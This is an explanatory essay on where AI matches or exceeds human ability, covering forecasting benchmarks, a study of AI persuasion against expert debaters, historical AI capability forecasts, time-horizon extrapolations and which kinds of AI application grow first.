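People could reliably notice a height difference of about 8.5% by touch alone. If the image is so noisy that sight is as uncertain as touch, the formula gives 6.0% for the two senses together. Ernst and Banks varied the noise, and people's results with both senses stayed close to the formula's predictions.

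People therefore combined the two senses almost perfectly, yet anyone with a ruler could have measured the ridge more accurately. They were close to the best possible accuracy only for the information their eyes and hands gave them. A machine that gets more information can do better. This matters for forecasting and persuasion too, because AI can read and write far more than a person can.

Chess players are much further from the ceiling. Nobody can calculate perfect play, but the best programs show at least how far below it people must be. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander measures this gap with handicaps. When computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn head start would have given people the advantage again. The programs can now give away 2.4 pawns. According to Alexander, three pawns is about three times the difference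 between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the most important human limitation is speed, which explains why machines dominate chess but is irrelevant in most areas. They expect AI to "blow past human performance" at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They think many others, such as forecasting and persuasion, have a high "irreducible error" caused by chance, and that people are essentially near that limit.

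Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They add that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion.

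### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is:

B = (p − o)²

Someone who gives an election win a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If q is the best probability anyone could give with the available information, the expected score is:

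expected B = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. When q is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22. A mistake of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while luck moves the score on a single question by much more. If every question were like this one, the better forecaster would need about 340 independent questions to lead by two standard errors, far more than most contests between people and AI have.

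### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from data such as share prices, and half from market questions, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Lower scores are better. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081.

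By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the others). That result does not show that they are equally accurate. Cassi's system, which combines several models and searches for current information, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

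Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024. AI systems now answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but admits that this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

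According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters also had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. About eight people on average answered each question. Good Judgment normally uses at least 16, who discuss the question and revise their answers as news arrives.

These objections are reasonable, and they probably mean that ForecastBench underrates the best people. But they also weaken the case for a limit, because if superforecasters do better with more time and in teams, the individuals tested can't have been close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is more likely to hold for teams than for individuals, but ForecastBench hasn't tested teams.

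Another objection is that AI systems may just copy market prices. On questions where GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, was given the current market price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, found that none of the 527 entrants on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the prices they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their similar scores on market questions may partly reflect information already in the prices.

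Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In September 2025, superforecasters were correctly certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. But a single event is weak evidence, since a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064 instead of zero.

### Live contests on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus has both sides answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. In early 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, forecast 99 questions, according to Metaculus. A score below zero means that the bots did worse:

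| Period | Bots' score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* concludes that the professionals' remaining lead could easily be luck. On the logarithmic scale, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a 49% probability when the professionals gave it 60%. At −1.25, the bots would give it 59%.

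Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots have since taken first, second and fifth place in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. A few months earlier, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The winning bot's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

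Less specialised forecasters may already be well behind AI. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a study in which AI models and people predicted which of 30 crowdfunding projects would raise more money. Given a pair of projects, the best model picked the one that raised more nearly four times in five, and the best people did so three times in five. Adding human judgements to the model's made the predictions less accurate. The people were 346 managers and three investors, and the researchers note that business forecasting has no recognised top forecasters to test AI against.

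### How much room there is above the best forecasters

Some limits on forecasting are physical. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow quickly. Nobody knows where the limit is for elections and wars.

Alexander discusses Daniel Reeves's argument that there is little room left to improve on human forecasts. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues keep matches even, for instance with salary caps. The markets' Brier score on the football games was 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while profess forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13 on Metaculus questions, which are mostly about geopolitics.

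He then makes three guesses at the ceiling, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. To show what they mean, he imagines a market that gives an event a 50% chance when the event will in fact happen. The last column below is a separate calculation of how far the best possible forecasts would typically be from the market's 50%, assuming that their probabilities are well calibrated:

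| Assumed size of the gain over the best people | Ceiling | Average forecast for an event that happens | Typical distance from the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 14 points |
| As large as from ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, an elite team | 65 | 56% | 17 points |
| As large as from the best chess players to the best programs | 85 | 62% | 24 points |

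The average gain looks small because even a very good forecaster sometimes moves the wrong way. But a forecaster who typically and justifiably differs from the market by 14 points would be very useful. These guesses are analogies, and Alexander admits that some of the conversions are rough. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%.

Disagreement between forecasters gives firmer evidence that there is some room. For any two forecasts p₁ and p₂, the Brier score of their average is lower than the average of their two scores by exactly:

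(p₁ − p₂)² / 4

If two equally accurate forecasters typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts improves the score by 0.01, so neither can have reached the limit of accuracy. Bot developers take advantage of this. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts.

AI may also get closer to the ceiling by doing more research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It still can't open some web pages that people can read, which suggests that easy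 improvements remain.

For now, AI is about as good as the best human forecasters on standard questions that resolve within months. Later in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI as equal to or better than top people on such questions, but left open how well it does on long-term questions or on questions about what effects a policy would have. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but their explanation has little support. The bots caught up after trailing by about 20 points a year earlier, and nothing yet shows that they will stop there. If their progress levelled off just above the best human teams over the next year or two, that would be much better evidence of a limit.

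### AI against expert persuaders

AI has a clear lead in persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The paper is a preprint and has not yet gone through a journal's peer review, but the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data.

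In the first three experiments, people in an online panel rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

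| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. The last row compares them with the AI models in the same experiment, whose effect was slightly larger than the overall average. The best human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI average of 13.9.

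### Whether speed and volume explain the result

The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This is good evidence that length and speed together explain the lead, though the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers think the lead comes from the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and people were poor at noticing false ones.

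But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6 per conversation with coaching. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose their arguments well.

Some of the gap also comes from the rules. Nobody could paste in text, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a library of prepared answers could send 300 words almost immediately, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly allowed people simple tools. Nobody knows how much of the lead would remain if people could use prepared answers, or if the conversation were spoken, since an AI system can't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow.

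### Donations and self-interest

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers probably didn't usually work by text chat.

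The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers resurveyed about 2,800 participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

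In text conversations about policy, AI's immediate persuasive effect is about 40% larger than that of the best people tested, so people are clearly not near a ceiling there. Speed seems to be a large part of the reason, although Narayanan and Kapoor considered it irrelevant to most tasks. But their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and the donation experiment, in which people could give away part of £1, hardly tests that. They had already objected to an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily, and the £1 experiment is an even weaker test. It remains unknown whether AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting someone to hand over their savings, and no ethics board would approve an experiment that could settle it.

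## What the asymmetry implies for capability forecasts

If machines overtake people first where people are weakest, a forecaster can use that pattern to guess the order of future progress, but not the dates. Moravec in 1998 and hundreds of AI researchers in 2016 predicted dates, while Erdil in December 2024 predicted only an order. Enough has happened since to check much of what they predicted.

### Moravec's rising water

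Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot researchers had already written programs that do similar work. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movements at a million points in an image, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

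1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate of the retina's processing speed by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume is crude. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's power by only 1,000 and give 10¹². But because computers were getting faster exponentially, even a hundredfold error, or 6.6 doublings, would move the date by only about ten years if speed doubles every 18 months.

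Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This only weakly supports his estimate, because nobody knew the real fraction.

The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec predicted. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, does about 80 trillion operations per second, close to Moravec's 100 trillion. The comparison is loose because the card reaches that speed only when it does many simple calculations at once.

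A computer as fast as a brain would still need thirty years to learn what a brain learns in thirty years. Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful, which would cut the time to 11 days, and then copy the results into many robots. Developers now train AI models in much the same way.

Moravec also imagined human abilities as a landscape, with water rising over it as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

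That date is still more than twenty years away, but AI hasn't advanced evenly across Moravec's map. Chess and theorem proving are both foothills on the map, yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, while programs that could prove a wide range of difficult theorems arrived only in the 2020s. AI models now change people's minds in text conversations more than elite debaters do, so they have already surpassed people on part of one peak. Fung reports that robots can outrun the fastest sprinter on a flat track, but robots still handle objects far more slowly than people do.

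AI progress depends on data and training methods as well as computing power. It is therefore more accurate to think of each area as having its own level of AI capability, which rises at its own speed, than to think of a single level for all areas.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and a random group of 24 to 52 researchers answered each question. Each date below is when the group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance that AI would have achieved the milestone.

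People mostly remember the survey for one mistake. According to the appendix, the researchers expected robots to fold laundry in 5.6 years but thought the Putnam contest, a mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, was 33.8 years off.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Early 2022 | Apparently not yet, by late 2026 |
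| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | 2020, on the 57 standard games |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | Early 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | December 2025, with extra time |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | About 2060 | Not clearly by mid-2026 |

The poker result comes from Pluribus, a program by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook that beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the Atari games. The best evidence for the essay is OpenAI's report that GPT-4 earned the top grade on a high-school US history exam that includes essays.

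Robots are close to the laundry milestone, but it requires speed as well as quality. The robot that Popular Science described worked at 68% of a person's pace, and only on towels. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) repeats the company's figures for its home robot, but a high success rate doesn't show that the robot could keep up with a shop assistant.

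The AI startup Axiom entered its program AxiomProver in the Putnam in December 2025. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the program received the problems at the same time as the students and solved eight of the twelve before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. Axiom has published the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so outsiders can verify them.

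Each problem is worth ten points, so eight solutions would earn 80. The best student scored 110, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), so the program would have finished behind that student under exam conditions. But the survey's milestone doesn't mention a time limit, and the program solved all the problems within a few more days.

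The Putnam forecast was about 24 years too late, and the laundry forecast is already more than four years too early. The researchers may have judged the tasks by how hard they are for people, and the Putnam is extremely hard. Half of the 4,335 contestants in 2025 scored 2 points or fewer out of 120. Erdil would take the enormous gap between the median student and the best one as a sign that AI would master the contest early. Shop assistants presumably differ much less at folding shirts. His rule puts these two tasks in the right order, unlike the researchers' forecasts.

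In 2019, researchers still underestimated how soon AI would do well in the Putnam math competition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a follow-up survey from that year, in which 27 researchers gave a median chance of 5% that it would happen within ten years and 50% within fifty. It happened in six years. The 5% forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.90, where lower is better, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. In the same survey, 16 researchers gave a median chance of 55% that robots would be able to fold laundry within ten years, a period that ends in 2029.

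Six milestones out of 32 are a small sample, and people remember laundry and the Putnam because the contrast is so striking, which is the kind of selection Narayanan warns about. Still, most of the mental tasks in the table came early, and the physical one is late. A proper test would grade all 32, including awkward ones such as building any LEGO set from its instructions, which the researchers expected by late 2024.

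The wording of the questions also changed the answers. Some researchers estimated the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability of being achieved, and others estimated the probability that it would be achieved by a given year. Grace's (2017) blog post about the survey reports that the median respondent expected 16 of the 32 milestones within ten years under one wording and 28 under the other. But the Putnam was among the four milestones that researchers placed more than ten years away under both, so the wording doesn't explain that mistake.

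### Grading Erdil's order

Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art and large parts of management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He was right about mathematics. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original problems, was supposed to stay difficult for AI for a long time, especially the research-level problems in Tier 4, its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

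The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because between them Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43. But those changes alone could hardly have raised the score from 5% to nearly 98%.

FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, and solving such problems is only part of a mathematician's work. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, a June 2026 news report for *Nature*, Castelvecchi describes First Proof, a test on previously unseen problems. The best AI model scored 6 out of 10, which Castelvecchi puts below the level of top mathematicians. Given how quickly AI systems improved on FrontierMath, this result may already be out of date. The record in science more broadly is mixed. For example, the two AI-written papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues were clearly rejected.

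Software engineering also fits Erdil's order. The best models have progressed from completing tasks that take a programmer minutes to completing tasks that take many hours, though maintainers would still reject much of the code. At the other end of that order, mechanics, plumbers and surgeons are at little risk yet from robots, which fail about half of a set of household tasks in their makers' own tests.

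Art is much harder to grade. The 2016 survey includes two possible tests: a song good enough for the US Top 40, which researchers expected in late 2027, and a story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list, which they expected in 2049. But sales also depend on marketing and on whether buyers care that a person made the work, so neither test measures only quality.

Erdil expected managers to keep their jobs and become much more productive. AI systems can now do some tasks that senior managers need to do, such as estimating how likely an event is or arguing persuasively in writing. Nobody has shown that companies are much better run as a result.

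Erdil's order therefore holds wherever anyone can measure it, but this is a weaker success than it seems. He published it a week after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, so rapid progress in mathematics was already visible. Wei and Karpathy would also have put mathematics and software first, because a program can check the answers. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for art and management, which are new in evolutionary terms but hard to check, and these are the two cases without a clear result.

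### How far behind a slower domain is

A forecaster who knows the time horizons in two domains can turn the gap between them into a delay. If the leading domain's horizon is R times as long, and the slower domain's horizon doubles every D months, the slower domain reaches the leader's current level after:

delay = D × log₂ R

METR found in 2025 that horizons for computer use were roughly 50 times shorter than those for software and mathematics. Closing that gap takes 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling, which is close to METR's own estimate of two years.

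If both domains double every four months, the leader stays 50 times ahead and the delay stays at 23 months. If the slower one doubles only every 20 months, the gap keeps growing:

| | Slower domain doubles every 4 months | Slower domain doubles every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the leader's current level | 23 months | 9.4 years |
| Leader's advantage today | 50-fold | 50-fold |
| Leader's advantage after one year | 50-fold | About 260-fold |
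| Leader's advantage after two years | 50-fold | About 1,400-fold |

In the last column, the slower domain needs more than nine years to reach the leader's current level, even though the leader passed the slower domain's current level only 23 months ago. Every month that passes adds another four months to that delay.

The twenty-month figure is METR's estimate for Tesla's driver-assistance system. METR measured driving by a different method, so the table illustrates the effect of slow progress and is not a forecast for self-driving cars. METR had only one domain with short horizons, computer use, and couldn't say whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate.

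Computer use seems to have improved steadily since then, but more slowly. The best agents had a horizon of about two minutes in March 2025. If the horizon had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 27 minutes by June 2026. The rough estimates from the two OSWorld benchmarks are between 7 and 13 minutes, which implies a doubling time of roughly six to eight months. Because the estimates come from different tests, this is only weak evidence that computer use is falling further behind.

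The same question arises for the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same domain because they are easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. But it doesn't know whether real tasks are harder by a constant factor or whether progress on them is slower. Commenting on a repost of an essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, METR's Thomas Kwa predicted a constant factor, while another commenter expected slower progress on benchmarks that track economic value more closely.

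The disagreement matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose AI's horizon is ten times shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks. If both horizons double every four months, AI reaches today's benchmark level on real tasks in 13 months. If the horizon on real tasks doubles every eight months while the benchmark horizon still doubles every four, that takes 27 months, and by then the gap has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold.

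Requiring high reliability adds a further delay. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, estimates that a system's horizon for 99% success is about 100 times shorter than its horizon for 50% success. If horizons double every four months, systems would take about 27 months to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 99% of the time. METR's average slope of 0.6 implies a 200-fold difference and a delay of 31 months. Ho warns that there is too little data at such high success rates for the estimate to be precise.

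### Why "human level at everything" comes late

If T₁ to Tₙ are the dates when AI reaches human level at each of n skills, it reaches human level at all of them at:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The date when AI reaches human level at every skill depends only on the last skill to get there. Suppose human level means a horizon of 100 minutes, and AI now has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use. If both double every four months, AI will reach human level at computer use in 23 months. By then its software horizon will be 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks, so a system that has just reached human level at both skills will already be far beyond it at software.

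With a 20-month doubling time for computer use, the same calculation would give a software horizon of tens of thousands of years by the time computer use reached 100 minutes. That figure isn't a realistic forecast, because the trend would almost certainly break long before then. But the more unevenly AI improves, the further ahead of people it will be in most areas when it matches them in the last one. So a forecaster who waits for human-level AI before expecting large effects may wait too long.

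Adding skills to a definition can only delay the date at which AI meets it. Suppose there are ten skills, each with a 90% chance of reaching human level by 2040. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten will have done so is only 35%. The chances aren't independent, because better general models help with many skills at once, so the true figure lies between 35% and 90%.

### What a definition leaves out

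Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) leave out physical work, so a system could meet them without capable robots. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

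The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the condition that AGI happens at all. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever happening, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. With linear interpolation between the reported points, the overall probability passes 50% in about 2057 or 2058.

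The definition is still demanding, because a single occupation that AI couldn't yet do would delay the date. But it excludes plumbing, surgery and laundry. Ho notes that by some measures only about 35% of tasks in the American economy can be done remotely. Remote work differs slightly from the work the definition covers, since teaching is mostly mental but often has to be done in person. Even so, AI could meet the institute's definition while people still did most of the economy's physical work.

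Grace and colleagues used a broader definition in 2016, under which unaided machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by about 2061. The institute's date is about a decade earlier, as one would expect of a narrower definition. But AI also progressed for ten years between the surveys, and the institute asked different people and used a conditional question.

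In the 2016 survey, wording alone made an even larger difference. Some researchers estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation. This should happen no later than machines doing every task better and more cheaply, but they gave it a 50% chance only after 122 years. The estimates for their own job, AI researcher, ranged from 80 years for those who had studied in Europe to 124 for those from North America. Together, the answers imply that machines would do every task better than people decades before they could do AI research. People seem to think of different obstacles when they hear "occupation" instead of "task".

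Who is asked can also affect a forecast more than the definition does. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a self-selected group, many of them early in AI careers, who were asked about much the same broad definition as in 2016, apparently including robotics. Half of them expected machines that met this definition by 2030, twenty years before the institute's experts expect a system that doesn't have to do physical tasks.

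### What a forecaster should look at

A forecaster would look at different facts under each of the four positions. Suppose the forecaster wants to predict when AI will be able to prepare a small company's tax return, which takes an accountant ten hours. On the evolutionary view, the forecaster should ask how long people have been doing such work and how much their skill at it varies. Tax returns are recent, they require hardly any perception or movement, and good accountants are much better at them than most people. So AI should be able to prepare them much sooner than it can repair a boiler, but this view can't be used to predict a date.

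METR's method gives a forecast for preparing tax returns. Most of this work is moving between documents, email and accounting software, so the horizon for computer use is more relevant than the one for programming. If that horizon is now about 10 minutes, a return that takes a person 600 minutes is 60 times as long, or 5.9 doublings away. AI would complete half of such returns in about two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and in nearly three and a half years if it doubles every seven. A company that wanted 99% of its returns to be right would have to wait at least two years longer.

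Wei and Karpathy would ask how much of a tax return a program can check, and whether AI companies are training on such tasks. A program can confirm that the totals agree with the bank records, but judging whether a dinner was a business expense is harder. If developers built thousands of realistic practice returns with answer keys, progress could be much faster than the trend for computer use as a whole.

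Narayanan's objections apply to the evidence a forecaster uses. The forecaster should decide in advance which tax returns count and draw them at random from real cases, including those with missing receipts and clients who change their minds. A demonstration on a few tidy examples would show little about other returns. If most of the difficulty comes from what the client forgot to mention, the task is more open than it looks, and a forecast based on a horizon measured on closed tasks will be too early.

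Human difficulty is most useful for comparing tasks within one domain. Axiom concludes from the Putnam that different things are hard for people and for machines. For example, one argument that a person could sketch in a couple of paragraphs took its program 2,054 lines. But the exam's organisers number the problems in each half roughly from easiest to hardest, and the program's times mostly followed that order. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives 110, 185 and 165 minutes for the first three problems, and Axiom's article gives 518 minutes for the fifth and about 300 for the sixth. The rank correlation between problem order and time is 0.8, although five problems are too few to rule out chance.

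### When a comparison with people adds nothing

Once a domain has its own record of AI results, comparing them with human results often adds nothing to the forecast. In the ImageNet contest, the programs' error rate fell below the human rate in 2015 without any notable change in the trend. Someone who extended the trend from earlier years would have predicted the error rate well without knowing how accurate people were. The human rate was useful only for identifying when the programs became better than a person at the test.

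Expert judgement can even be worse than extrapolating the trend. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028. In May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR measured an 80% success rate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on tasks that take people 3 hours and 6 minutes. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from there, which AI would reach in late 2026 if each doubling took four months, or in early 2027 if each took seven. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but progress would have to slow a lot for their date to be right. It may be hard to tell who was right, because METR has few tasks long enough to measure this.

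Extrapolating a trend gives a bad forecast when the trend comes from the wrong domain. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch AI, that someone who had measured time horizons on chess would have concluded that AI in the early 1990s could handle tasks of hours or days. That conclusion would have been fair for chess programs but absurd for everything else. Some researchers at the time thought mastering chess would bring general intelligence much closer, so a forecaster could plausibly have made this mistake. Ho wonders whether today's focus on software is the same mistake.

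Extrapolating a trend also requires some earlier success. ARC-AGI-1 scores hardly moved for four years and then rose steeply, so a forecaster in 2023 had almost no trend to extrapolate. Erdil thinks comparisons with the brain are most useful for tasks that AI can't do at all, because those comparisons may be the only information available. A forecaster can still say which of those tasks AI is likely to learn later than others, but any date is mostly a guess.

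## Which applications of AI are likely to grow and which to shrink

How widely people use AI for a task depends both on how well AI does it and on what the alternative costs. A robot that folds laundry as well as a shop assistant competes with fairly cheap labour, while a program that predicts a protein's shape competes with months of laboratory work.

### Three kinds of application

Some applications, such as web search and protein structure prediction, do what people can't do at all. Someone who glanced at a billion web pages for ten seconds each would need about 1,400 working years. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. No person could reliably work out a protein's structure from its chemical sequence alone. Biologists had determined about 200,000 structures by experiment by early 2023, after some fifty years of work. The public database of AlphaFold's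 predictions holds more than 200 million.

Other applications do work that people can do, but only slowly or badly. A translator who manages 2,500 words a day needs 40 working days for a long novel, which a language model can translate within minutes, though less carefully. Routine programming is the largest new market of this kind. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its programming tool Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

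The third kind imitates what people do cheaply and well, such as tidying a room. This market has hardly begun. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X started taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, and said that remote human operators would help with chores it had not learned. A household that pays a cleaner $30 an hour for two hours a week spends $3,120 a year. At that rate, a robot that did the same work as well would take more than six years to pay for itself, not counting repairs.

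That calculation is one reason the first two kinds grew sooner. Nobody will pay much more for a machine than for a person who does the job equally well, but if no person can do it, the price can rise to whatever the result is worth. Buyers also tolerate more mistakes when they have no good alternative. A biologist can plan an experiment using a protein prediction that is only probably right, but a household will not keep a robot that breaks a glass every week. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, while every home needs its own robot.

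People's weakness at a task doesn't guarantee a market for AI, though. Neither people nor AI can reliably predict next year's share prices, for example. As Narayanan's table of tasks suggests, looking only at successful products leaves out the tasks that are hard for both.

### Work that existed because machines could not see

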